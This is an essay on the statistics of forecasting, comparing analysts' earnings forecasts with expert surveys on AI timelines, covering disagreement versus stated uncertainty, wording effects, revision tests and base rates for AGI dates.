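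Another test uses share returns. In 2002 Karl Diether, Christopher Malloy and Anna Scherbina sorted American companies into five groups by the dispersion of their earnings forecasts. Shares in the group with the most disagreement returned about 9.5 percentage points a year less than those in the group with the least. If dispersion measured risk, they should have returned more, because investors demand higher returns for bearing risk. Some earlier studies with small samples had found that high-dispersion shares did return more. Diether and colleagues concluded that dispersion measures differences of opinion, and explained the low returns with an idea Edward Miller published in 1977.

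Suppose a share is worth $10, and investors variously value it at $8, $10 and $12. Those who value it at $8 could bet against it by borrowing shares and selling them, but this is expensive, and many funds aren't allowed to do it. The optimists therefore push the price close to $12, and they lose about 17% when it falls to $10. If everyone had valued the share at $10, nobody would have overpaid.

Timothy Johnson offered a rival explanation in 2004, in which dispersion does measure uncertainty. Shareholders keep whatever a company is worth above its debts and can't lose more than they paid. Take a company with assets of $100 and debts of $90. If the value of the assets is certain, the shares are worth $10, and a $1 rise in the assets lifts them by 10%. If the assets are equally likely to turn out to be worth $80 or $120, the shares will end up worth nothing or $30, so they are worth about $15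 now, and a $1 rise in the assets lifts them by only about 3%. Shares that respond less to the market as a whole earn a lower return on average. Johnson's explanation implies the effect should be stronger for companies with more debt, and the data supported this.

Low returns alone therefore don't show what dispersion measures. In 2009 Orie Barron, Mary Harris Stanford and Yong Yu applied the 1998 decomposition to the puzzle. They found that a high level of dispersion mostly reflected uncertainty, which supports Johnson, while changes in dispersion mostly reflected changes in how much the analysts' information differed. If the same is true of AI panels, a sudden increase in disagreement after a major new model is weak evidence that the experts have become less sure.

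### Forecasters who state their own uncertainty

A more direct approach is to ask forecasters how uncertain they are. The Survey of Professional Forecasters has done this since 1968 by asking economists to divide 100% among ranges of possible inflation and output growth. Two economists who both expect 3% inflation and think anything from 1% to 5% is plausible agree with each other but are very uncertain.

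In 1987, Victor Zarnowitz and Louis Lambros compared the disagreement among economists' forecasts with the uncertainty the economists reported. Disagreement usually understated that uncertainty, and the two were only loosely related. Paolo Giordani and Paul Söderlind argued in 2003 that disagreement was a better stand-in for uncertainty than people had thought, but in 2010 Robert Rich and Joseph Tracy found little support for using it that way.

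Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng showed in 2010 why how well disagreement measures uncertainty might depend on the period. By their reasoning, a forecaster's uncertainty equals the disagreement among forecasters plus the expected size of future shocks that will affect everyone, which is Barron and colleagues' *V* = *C* + *D* applied over time. Disagreement tracks uncertainty well when the economy is stable and the outcome is close, because the shared part is then small or steady, but not when shocks are large or the outcome is years away. AI timelines have a long horizon and an unstable environment, so disagreement should be a poor guide to the uncertainty about them.

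Forecasters can also misjudge their own uncertainty. Michael Clements found in 2014 that American economists' forecast ranges were too narrow at horizons of a year or more, but too wide at short horizons.

### How LEAP's variation splits

LEAP's experts give ranges as well as medians, so the panel can measure stated uncertainty and disagreement on the same questions. Murphy and colleagues fit a curve to each expert's three percentiles and combine the curves into one pooled distribution. The variance of that distribution has two parts:

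$$\text{total variance} = \text{average of the experts' own variances} + \text{variance of the experts' means}.$$

The first term is the experts' stated uncertainty, and the second is their disagreement. Across all the questions that allow the calculation, stated uncertainty accounts for 49% of the total and disagreement for 51%.

On at least one question, disagreement grew faster with the horizon than stated uncertainty did. LEAP asked what share of American work hours would involve help from generative AI. For 2025, the pooled distribution had a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points, with stated uncertainty making up 65% of the variance and disagreement the rest. For 2030, the standard deviation was 22 points, and stated uncertainty made up 53% of the variance. Stated uncertainty therefore grew from about 4.6 points to 16, and disagreement from about 3.4 to 15.

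We can use these shares to check the experts' confidence before any outcomes are known. By the identity that explained the Estimize results, the squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus the variance among them. This difference can't be negative, so the average squared error is at least as large as the variance among the forecasts. Experts who judge their uncertainty correctly expect squared errors equal to the variances they state. On a well-calibrated panel, stated uncertainty should therefore make up at least half of the total, and exactly half only if the panel's average forecast turns out to be exactly right.

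LEAP's experts, at 49%, are slightly below that minimum. On the share of drug revenue in 2030 that will come from drugs discovered with AI, stated uncertainty makes up only 41%. Even if the average forecast were exactly right, the experts would need to increase their stated variance by 44% to be consistent with their disagreement. The public's figure across all questions is 37%. The experts are probably overconfident as a group, though this check can't identify which of them are. The result also depends on the shape of the fitted curves beyond the 25th and 75th percentiles, and a few careless answers would inflate the disagreement.

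The pooled distribution does not correct for this. Murphy and colleagues warn that combining well-calibrated forecasts in this way gives a badly calibrated result. A careful expert's range already allows for the possibility that the other experts are right, so adding the disagreement between experts counts that possibility twice. If the experts are overconfident, the extra width may help, but it will be the right amount only by luck.

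### Economists on the effects of AI

The split came out very differently in a survey about the economy. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked for 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, first overall and then assuming rapid AI progress, a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030.

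| Question | Group | Stated uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All LEAP questions with ranges | Experts | 49% | 51% |
| All LEAP questions with ranges | Public | 37% | 63% |
| Economic growth, 2030 | Economists | 84% | 16% |
| Economic growth, 2050 | Economists | 80% | 20% |
| Share of adults working or seeking work, 2050 | Economists | 60% | 40% |
| Share of adults working or seeking work, 2050 | AI experts | 38% | 62% |

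Every group's median forecast for growth was about 2.5% a year by 2030, but the median economist's range ran from 1% to 4%. The dispersion of the economists' means was about 0.6 percentage points, while their stated uncertainty was about 1.4. If they judge their uncertainty well, the difference between the two variances is the variance of the error they share, and their average forecast will typically be off by about 1.2 points, twice the dispersion.

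Economic growth, unlike drug discovery by AI, has decades of history, which the survey displayed prominently. Karger and colleagues suspect that this may have anchored the forecasters to past growth, which would make them agree more. Their method also raises stated uncertainty's share of the variance, because it drops some people with narrow ranges. To split the variance by scenario, they had to exclude forecasters whose answers were inconsistent, which can happen when a person's overall range is too narrow for the chance they gave to rapid progress. This removed 16% of the economists' growth forecasts for 2050 and 42% of the public's labor force forecasts for that year.

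Karger and colleagues found that the surveyed economists disagreed more about growth within a given scenario than about the probability of each scenario. The first kind of disagreement made up 16.1% of the variance for 2030, and the second only 0.3%. This is the reverse of what the economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025, that people differ over AI's economic effects mainly because they differ over how fast AI will improve.

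The smallness of the second figure follows partly from how little difference the economists expect rapid AI to make. In the calculation, disagreement about AI's pace contributes

$$(\text{growth with rapid AI} - \text{growth without it})^2 \times \text{variance of the probabilities}.$$

If rapid AI adds one percentage point to growth and the economists' probabilities of rapid AI have a standard deviation of 12 points, disagreement about AI's pace produces a standard deviation of only about 0.12 points in their growth forecasts. If they expected rapid AI to add ten points, as some technologists do, the same disagreement would produce a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Karger and colleagues also note that two economists who both say "rapid" may picture different capabilities. Some disagreement about AI would then look like disagreement about economics.

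### The same question in different words

Stated uncertainty and disagreement both come from answers to one version of a question, so neither shows how far the answers would move if the question changed. They can move by decades. ESPAI's 50% date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labor. Grace and colleagues suggest two more possible explanations for this gap. Respondents may have thought of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, or they may have given the date when they expected firms to adopt the machines.

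Everyone who answered the HLMI question saw the same wording, so the spread of their answers doesn't reflect the 69-year gap. The survey's confidence interval doesn't reflect it either. The interval was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 only because the larger sample gave a more precise estimate of average opinion, not because respondents agreed more.

The other wording effect in ESPAI inflates disagreement instead. The half of respondents who gave years put HLMI 17 years away, and the half who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Even if they had all held the same view of AI, combining the two halves would have produced a variance of about 72 (8.5 squared), which a reader would mistake for a difference of opinion.

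The same gap may not appear in other surveys. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) used the same two versions of the question to ask 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when AI would have experiences such as seeing or feeling pain. After they fitted a curve to each person's answers, the two versions did not differ significantly. The researchers' raw answers still differed in the same direction as ESPAI's. Those who gave years put the 50% date at 2050, while those who gave probabilities said 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100, and a straight line between those points reaches 50% around 2070. But people who gave years could not answer "never", which may by itself have made their dates earlier.

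The effect of wording varies, so each survey has to measure it. If a survey randomly assigns respondents to two or three wordings, the variance of the group averages is a third component, alongside stated uncertainty and disagreement. The forecasts for HLMI and full automation, which ought to arrive at nearly the same time, are 69 years apart. The wording component would be the square of half that gap, or about 1,190 squared years, which is far larger than the variance a typical expert would give for either date.

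### Two camps and one median

Suppose half of a panel expects AGI around 2032, with a standard deviation of 4 years, and the other half around 2056, with a standard deviation of 8. The average of the two stated variances is (16 + 64)/2 = 40. The panel's mean is 2044, 12 years from each half's mean, so the variance between the halves is 12² = 144. The total variance is 40 + 144 = 184, so the standard deviation of the combined forecast is 13.6 years.

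A second panel might agree completely, with every member centered on 2044 and giving a standard deviation of 13.6 years. The two panels have the same mean and the same total variance, but their forecasts have little else in common (all the curves in this example are normal):

| Chance of AGI by | Early half | Late half | Divided panel | United panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 77% | Under 1% | 39% | 25% |
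| 2040 | 98% | 2% | 50% | 38% |
| 2050 | Almost 100% | 23% | 61% | 67% |
| 2060 | Almost 100% | 69% | 85% | 88% |

The divided panel's pooled curve reaches 50% in 2040, so a survey that published only the median would report 2040. No panelist thinks AGI is likely to arrive that year, because half of them are 98% sure that it will already exist and the other half are 98% sure that it won't. The pooled chance of AGI arriving during 2040 is about 1%, compared with 5% for 2032.

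If the survey instead published the median of the panelists' own medians, the result would be even less stable. Adding one panelist with an early forecast would move it to 2032, and adding one with a late forecast would move it to 2056.

The two panels also warrant different plans. On the divided panel, disagreement between the halves accounts for 144 of the total variance of 184, so finding out which half is right would remove 78% of the variance. Waiting will provide much of that information. If 2036 ends without AGI, the weight on the early half should fall from 50% to about 14%. The united panel has no such split, and its forecast would change only gradually if 2036 passed without AGI.

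By the earlier check, the two halves can't both be well calibrated, because disagreement makes up far more than half of the total. If AGI arrived in 2044, for example, the early half would be off by three of its standard deviations and the late half by one and a half of its own.

Experts may not notice that they are divided. In the 2023 ESPAI survey, 44% of researchers said they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, and only 10% said "a lot".

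A survey should therefore publish the pooled probability for several years, such as 2030, 2040 and 2060, and a chart of the individual medians, which would show any split into two camps. It should also report stated uncertainty and disagreement separately, and how much the question wording changed the answers. The forecasters' written reasons would help too, if they show what the camps disagree about. A planner who knows that one camp expects robotics to progress slowly and the other doesn't can track progress in that field.

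None of this reveals an error that all the forecasters share without suspecting it. The superforecasters who in 2021 predicted scores on the MATH benchmark were confident, and a reader who had treated their confidence as a margin of error would have ruled out the actual scores.

### Do questions with more disagreement have larger errors?

One such case can't settle whether disagreement is a useful warning. For it to be useful, questions with wide dispersion need only tend to have larger errors than questions with narrow dispersion. A researcher could test this on settled AI questions by correlating dispersion with the size of the median forecast's error, as Guedj and Bouchaud did for earnings.

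The errors first need a common scale, because missing a benchmark score by 10 points can't be compared directly with missing revenue by $10 billion. The researcher could measure scores in log-odds and revenue in logarithms. The test should also compare questions with similar horizons. Otherwise it might show only that people disagree more, and make larger errors, about 2030 than about next year. A perfect measure of uncertainty would have a correlation of roughly 0.5 with the size of the errors, so that is about the most to hope for from disagreement.

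If the true correlation were 0.46, the researcher would need about 35 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting it. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament has 38 settled questions, but only four are the kind of benchmark and Olympiad questions used in its AI comparison. The AI Digest survey that Epoch AI helped to analyze had about ten. LEAP will provide more, and Murphy and colleagues plan to compare the calibration of experts and the public as its questions settle. It will be harder to find independent questions than to find many questions, because forecasts of different benchmarks tend to be wrong together.

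LEAP's data would also show whether stated uncertainty predicts errors better than disagreement does, since the panel records both. If disagreement predicts errors, the slope of the fitted line gives the factor by which to widen the spread on new questions. If only stated uncertainty does, surveys should ask every forecaster for a range and publish the typical one. If neither does, the best margin of error is the average size of past errors at the same horizon, whether or not the experts agree.

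## What forecasts many years ahead are worth

Estimating a margin of error from past errors requires old forecasts made equally far ahead, and these are scarcer at longer horizons. Nearly every analyst who covers a company forecasts its earnings for this year and next. Fewer publish a figure for the third year, and for the fourth and fifth the consensus often comes from only one or two people. Averaging sixteen forecasts, the typical number for an S&P company, reduces the variance from analysts' individual errors to a sixteenth, but averaging two only halves it.

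Longer forecasts can also be checked against fewer outcomes. Since the early 1980s, I/B/E/S has collected analysts' forecasts of growth over the next few years, so it covers nine separate five-year periods. Each period includes thousands of companies, but a recession or boom affects most of them at once. The field of AI began in 1956, so it has existed for only two complete 25-year periods.

### One growth rate for several years

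Most analysts publish a single long-term growth rate instead of forecasting each distant year. This is the yearly rate at which they expect earnings to grow over the next three to five years. For a company that earns $2.00 a share, a rate of 14% implies about $3.85 a share after five years. The rate is hard to score because analysts don't commit to an exact period.

Analysts' long-term growth forecasts have a poor record. In 2003 Louis Chan, Jason Karceski and Josef Lakonishok compared them with the actual growth of American companies. The median forecast was about 14.5% a year, but median growth over the next five years was about 9% a year. If two companies start with the same earnings, the one growing at 14.5% earns 28% more after five years than the one growing at 9%. The share of companies that grew faster than the median for five years running was close to the one in 32 expected by chance,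 so past growth was almost no help in predicting how long fast growth would last.

Analysts' forecasts are most wrong for the companies they expect to grow fastest. Rafael La Porta showed in 1996 that shares in companies with the lowest forecast growth returned about 20 percentage points more over the following year than shares in those with the highest. Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli, La Porta and Andrei Shleifer repeated the analysis in 2019 with two more decades of data and found that the low-growth group returned about 15% in the next year and the high-growth group about 3%.

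Bordalo and colleagues' explanation is that analysts overreact to news. Companies that become giants usually grow fast early on, so fast growth does make a company more likely to become one. But future giants are rare even among fast growers, and analysts exaggerate the change in the odds. If 1% of all companies become giants and 5% of fast growers do, an analyst may act as if a fast grower's chance were 10%. Bordalo and colleagues estimated that analysts reacted to news about twice as strongly as it deserved.

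More data hasn't solved the problem, and may have made it worse. In a 2024 study, Olivier Dessaint, Thierry Foucault and Laurent Frésard measured how much of the variation in companies' later earnings each analyst's forecasts explained. Over the decades, short-term forecasts became more informative and long-term forecasts became less informative. The change was greater for analysts with more exposure to social media posts about the companies they covered. The researchers argue that analysts now do more short-term research and less long-term research because new sources, such as these posts, mostly contain information about the near future and so make short-term research easier.

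Guedj and Bouchaud found that even eleven months ahead, analysts forecast earnings no better than someone who assumed earnings would stay the same. In 2012, Mark Bradshaw and colleagues tested forecasts two and three years ahead. The most accurate method they tried was to extend analysts' forecasts for the next year, which beat the analysts' own longer forecasts. The forecasts for the next year therefore contained useful information about later years, and the longer forecasts added nothing to it.

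### AI's distant forecasts are plentiful

AI forecasters have the opposite problem. There are dozens of forecasts for 2040 or 2060, but almost none can be scored yet. The table lists some of the best known. Their milestones differ, so dates can be compared only within a series.

| Forecasters and date | Milestone | 50% date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 | 27 |
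| ESPAI, 2016 | HLMI | 2061 | 45 |
| ESPAI, 2022 | HLMI | 2060 | 37 |
| ESPAI, 2023 | HLMI | 2047 | 24 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | A fixed set of tests | 2060 | 38 |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Same | 2046 | 24 |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | A fixed set of tests | 2033 | 7 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 24 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | Same | 2047 | 21 |

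The oldest row comes from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), a survey answered by 170 of the 549 people asked. Müller and Bostrom remark that predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years away, no matter when people make them. The wait forecast in ESPAI fell from 45 years to 24, which is evidence against that pattern. But LEAP's experts in 2026 also forecast a wait of 24 years, for a milestone that excludes physical work and should therefore come sooner than HLMI. The two groups differ, and LEAP's includes many economists and policy specialists, so this doesn't prove that experts forecast the same wait whatever has happened.

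The Forecasting Research Institute explains that LEAP's median date of 2050 for AGI, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065, applies only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying by that 80% gives a chance of AGI of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance reaches 50% around 2057, seven years after the headline date.

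The Forecasting Research Institute has since surveyed the panel on other subjects. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. ESPAI's 2024 round would update the 2047 date, but AI Impacts still described its results as "coming soon" in its *FAQ*. The journal version of the 2023 survey, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), came out two years after the researchers answered.

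The newest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, which updates them about every quarter. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* gives the forecasters' medians for this milestone as of August 2026, which were November 2027 for Daniel Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. Their ranges differed more than their medians. Kokotajlo was 90% confident that it would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland was 90% confident only that it would arrive by October 2070.

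By November, Lifland and colleagues expected AI to reach even the harder milestone of replacing a company's human researchers in 2027. Lifland's date had moved at least two years earlier in less than three months. They also put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

### The few that can be scored

A few old forecasts can now be checked. In 1972, the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence. According to Müller and Bostrom, about 18% chose dates within 20 years and 19% chose 50 years, and both groups were too early. A quarter correctly said it would take more than 50 years.

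Later forecasts have erred the other way, by expecting progress to take too long. Participants at a 2009 conference on general AI gave AI a 50% chance of passing a third-grade exam by 2030, and language models were passing exams for much older students several years before then. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics such as a Millennium Prize Problem, but it took three. Sarma and colleagues note that a quarter of the experts in LEAP gave that event a 30% chance or less of happening by 2040. It happened within about a year.

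These examples can't show that distant AI forecasts are usually too late, because a forecast made in 2023 for 2050 can be scored by 2026 only if the event happened decades earlier than predicted. The forecasts from 1972 are old enough for us to see whether they were too early or too late.

Five-year forecasts are a better test. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of how AI would develop. Nardo's *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026) found that the technical forecasts had mostly held up. Kokotajlo predicted chatbots that write notes to themselves, then agents, and was roughly right about the amount of computing used in the largest training run of 2024. The forecasts about society did much worse. Kokotajlo expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps, and neither happened as described.

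### How a date should move when nothing happens

Most distant forecasts can't be scored, so the best evidence about them is how they change. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster gives AGI a 4% chance of arriving that year and has a mean arrival date of 2050. If AGI arrives in 2026, the mean moves 24 years earlier. To be consistent, the forecaster must balance this across the other 96% of cases, so if the year ends without AGI, the mean has to move about one year later, to 2051.

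The same reasoning applies to medians. If *F*(*t*) is the probability that a forecaster gave to the event happening by year *t*, and it hasn't happened, the new median is the year *m* for which

$$F(m) = \frac{1 + F(t)}{2}.$$

Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Someone who held those views in 2013 and had learned nothing since except that the milestone hadn't arrived should have changed 2040 to about 2044 by the end of 2022, and should change it to about 2048 by the end of 2026. (Both figures assume straight lines between the three points.)

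So a forecast date that stays the same has in effect moved earlier, and one that keeps moving earlier needs an explanation. ESPAI's date for HLMI went from 2061 in 2016 to 2060 in 2022. *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) first put the new date at 2059, before a small correction. Six uneventful years should have pushed the date later, so researchers had evidently seen something that brought HLMI closer, even though the date moved by only a year.

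A date that moves later may mean equally little. According to 80,000 Hours, the median forecast on Metaculus was 50 years away in 2020, later moved up to 2031, and then slipped to 2033 in the year to February 2026. About half of that two-year slip needed no news, though headlines could present it all as a loss of confidence in AI. At the start of that year, the forecasters' figures were close to an equal chance of AGI in each remaining year, and a forecaster with that view should move the date one year later for every year that passes without AGI.

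### The revision test

Economists have a more general test of whether forecasters respond properly to news. Let *F*<sub>1</sub> be an early forecast, *F*<sub>2</sub> a later one and *A* the outcome. Across many forecasts, the researcher estimates β in

$$A - F_2 = \alpha + \beta\,(F_2 - F_1) + \text{noise}.$$

The left side is the error that remains, and the bracket is the revision. If the forecasters used their information well, β is zero, because a forecaster who could predict the remaining error from the revision should already have corrected it. Suppose analysts raise a forecast from $1.00 to $1.10. If earnings after such revisions average $1.13, β is 0.3 and the analysts moved too little, while an average of $1.07 gives a β of −0.3 and means they moved too far. The long-term growth forecasts that Bordalo and colleagues studied gave a negative β.

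One problem with applying this test to AI forecasts is that a panel's average can fail it even when no member has made a mistake. Suppose every member of a large panel starts from 2050, and each then finds separate evidence that is exactly as reliable as that starting date. If the event will happen in 2040, the evidence averages 2040, but each person sensibly moves only halfway towards their own evidence, so the panel's average moves to 2045. The remaining error is another five years in the same direction, which makes β equal to 1 for the panel. A median that moves earlier year after year may therefore reflect private information that forecasters haven't shared, so the test has to use each individual's revisions.

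Careless errors can also make analysts appear to overreact. If an analyst mistypes a forecast 4 cents too high, the revision is 4 cents too high and the error 4 cents too low, which pushes β below zero. Tim de Silva and David Thesmar showed in 2024 that this kind of noise in analysts' forecasts grows with the horizon, enough to make β negative at long horizons by itself. They also found that what analysts know beyond a statistical model declines quickly as the horizon lengthens. AGI dates that people give after a few minutes' thought are presumably even noisier.

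We don't yet know when AGI will arrive, so researchers can't measure the error that remains after a forecast is revised, but they can test whether one revision predicts the next. When a consistent forecaster revises their probability that AGI will arrive by 2050, the change should be as likely to go too far as not far enough, so it shouldn't predict the next revision. Probabilities for a fixed year suit this test better than median dates, which drift as time passes.

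Large revisions also look less dramatic when stated as probabilities. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the ESPAI date for a 50% chance moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. In 2022 the researchers gave a 10% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2060, so linear interpolation gives about 33% by 2047. The 2023 figure for 2047 was 50%, an increase of 17 percentage points. The dates for the 32 specific tasks in both surveys moved by only a year on average, and 11 of them moved later.

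Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin worked out in 2021 how much movement is too much. If today's probability *p* is the average of the probabilities that a forecaster might hold tomorrow, then the squares of all the changes up to the day the question resolves should add up, on average, to

$$p\,(1-p).$$

For a 33% forecast, the expected total of squared revisions is about 0.22. The ESPAI revision accounted for 0.17², or 0.029, about an eighth of that total, in one of the 25 years before 2047. That is three times what an even pace would give, in the year when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. A consistent forecaster could easily have made such a revision, but ten of them would suggest that people were reacting to headlines.

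The limited evidence on AI forecasters' revisions suggests that they reacted too little. In 2022, ESPAI's researchers thought AI would be able to write simple Python code around 2027. In 2023 they moved this to 2025, which was the right direction but not far enough, as 80,000 Hours judges that AI could do it by 2024 at the latest and perhaps already in 2023. Similarly, nearly all the groups Todd examined had moved their dates earlier after 2022, but he found that most were still too slow over the 18 months to October 2026. Bordalo and colleagues found the opposite in analysts' forecasts of long-term growth, which overreacted, so applying a correction learned from analysts would have made these AI forecasts worse.

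Individual forecasters have changed direction more often. The start-up FutureSearch reports that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier in early 2026 after rapid progress at Anthropic. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update moved it to November 2027, and the November update moved it earlier still. Three moves would all go in the same direction by chance one time in four, so the direction alone proves little.

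The size of the changes is more troubling. The November change followed an estimate that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest of the project's models had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%. Either something unlikely happened or the model's range was too narrow. Lifland and colleagues list several possible faults in the model but couldn't settle on one.

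### Do good short-term forecasters see further?

The shortage of scored long-range forecasts matters much less if the people who best forecast next year also best forecast 2050. The 2022 tournament was partly a test of this. After 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of the risks facing humanity by 2100 and found that all the correlations were close to zero.

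That result shows that accurate and inaccurate forecasters gave similar answers to the long-range questions. Giving more weight to the accurate ones would therefore have hardly changed the tournament's long-range forecasts, even if their skill carries over to such questions. We can't yet tell whether it does, because those questions haven't resolved.

The measure of skill was also noisy, because with only 38 questions luck plays a large part in who scores best. Noise multiplies a correlation by the square root of the measure's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in skill. If that share was a quarter, a true correlation of 0.3 would have appeared as 0.15, which is hard to tell from zero with 169 participants.

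The next questions resolve in 2030, but the institute may learn less from them than it hopes. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the five AI experts who answered gave it 9%. A yes would favor the experts by nine to one, but a no, which both groups thought likely, would favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, too little to distinguish the groups.

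Long-range answers can at least be checked for consistency, and the participants did badly. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* compares the tournament with a survey that participants answered afterwards. The median superforecaster put the chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year at 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100. The longer period includes the shorter one, so its probability can't be lower. The AI experts gave 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100. About 26% of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at one half or more, yet 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years.

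The survey offered no reward, which may explain some of the carelessness. In the tournament itself, the organizers paid for long-range answers by reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn money for predicting what other good forecasters will say. This let the organizers reward a forecast for 2100 before 2100, but it also rewarded agreement. During the tournament, the spread of superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%. The spread among the AI experts, of whom there were only nine, grew by 35%, so the payments can't have made everyone converge.

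Skill may also fail to carry over because, as Nardo argues, people with good records on AI earned them by extending trends in the technology, while politics, war and public opinion will increasingly determine what happens next. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario supports this argument, and so does *AI 2027*, which had China merging its AI companies' efforts by mid-2026. The argument is weaker for a question like LEAP's, about what AI can do, but regulation or a disruption to chip supply could still delay AGI by years. The AI Futures Project now avoids the issue by forecasting what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible, so a reader who wants to know when something will actually happen has to add the delays.

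### Linked questions

Forecasters could instead tie each distant question to nearer ones that will resolve soon. The nearer question is useful if its answer would change the distant forecast a lot and if nobody is sure of it in advance. Let *q* be the chance of the near event, *a* the chance of the distant one if the near event happens, and *b* the chance if it doesn't. The share of the uncertainty about the distant event that the near one removes, on average, is

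$$\frac{q\,(1-q)\,(a-b)^2}{p\,(1-p)}, \quad \text{where } p = qa + (1-q)b.$$

Superforecasters in LEAP give about even odds that AI will be able to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028. Suppose one of them gives AGI by 2040 a 50% chance if that happens and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Their overall forecast for 2040 is then 35%, and learning what happened by 2028 would remove about 10% of the uncertainty about it. A forecaster might need a dozen such questions, on different subjects, to learn much about 2040. But each question would also commit the forecaster in advance to a revision, and readers could check whether they made it.

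The simplest model in the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* assumes that the gain from AI coding tools (uplift minus 1) doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated the uplift at 2 in August 2026, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. It would arrive in November 2027 with the doubling time of three and a half months that the update derives from surveys of Anthropic's staff.

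These two versions imply different uplifts, which people can check soon. By February 2027 the uplift should be about 3.3 if the doubling time is five months and about 4.3 if it is three and a half. But uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees estimated an uplift of 4 in April 2026, while METR had found between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study and warned that this was probably too low. A linked question needs a more reliable measure.

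The update also shows that agreement between several methods can mean little. Kokotajlo estimated the coder's date from uplift, company revenue and METR's time horizons, got nearly the same answer each time, and became somewhat more confident. But he had picked the inputs for all three, and the authors admit they may have leaned unconsciously toward their existing views. Three months later the group thought all of its dates had been too late.

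### Repeated panels

ESPAI invites a new set of researchers each time, so a change in its forecast date can reflect changes of mind, changes in who answered, or both. LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year project. Its first repeated question asked how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a ten-point scale, with electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, nine months apart, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

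Individual forecasts moved a good deal in both directions, which the averages don't show. The institute reports that 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point. People may have read different news, but some of them probably just answered a hard question differently on a different day. A third round would show which, because those who moved on real evidence should on average keep their new forecasts, while those who answered carelessly should drift back toward their earlier ones.

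Three years of panel data could show, for each question, whether panelists' revisions are predictable, which nobody has yet measured for AI. They won't show whether 2050 is a good date for AGI. The main limitation is that all the panelists see the same new models in the same months. If hundreds of people each revise twice, their revisions reflect only two rounds of news, so the institute would need to repeat many questions on unrelated subjects.

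Panels should also monitor how their short-term questions affect the long-term ones. LEAP has to score and pay for near-term accuracy first. If panelists behave like the analysts Dessaint and colleagues studied, they will spend more of their time on next year's benchmark scores and less on 2050. The institute already records how long each panelist takes to complete a survey, and could compare the time spent on each question.

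### Pulling forecasts toward a base rate

When forecasts are noisy or exaggerated, the usual correction is to pull them toward a base rate, meaning what normally happens in similar cases. For a growth forecast *g* and an average growth rate *ḡ*, the corrected forecast is

$$\bar g + k\,(g - \bar g),$$

where *k* is the fraction of past differences from the average that proved real. If average growth is 9%, an analyst forecasts 20% and *k* is 0.3, the corrected forecast is 12.3%. Chan and colleagues' results imply a small *k* for long-term growth. Both numbers come from the record of thousands of companies, and hardly anyone disputes what the reference group should be.

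For AGI, people do dispute it. One candidate is the field's own record. Laplace's rule, an old formula for the chance of something that has never happened, says that after *n* years without success, the chance of *m* more years without success is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). With 70 years of failure since 1956, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 25%, and it reaches 50% only in 2097. Tom Davidson worked through many versions of this calculation in a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy and settled on about 8% by 2036.

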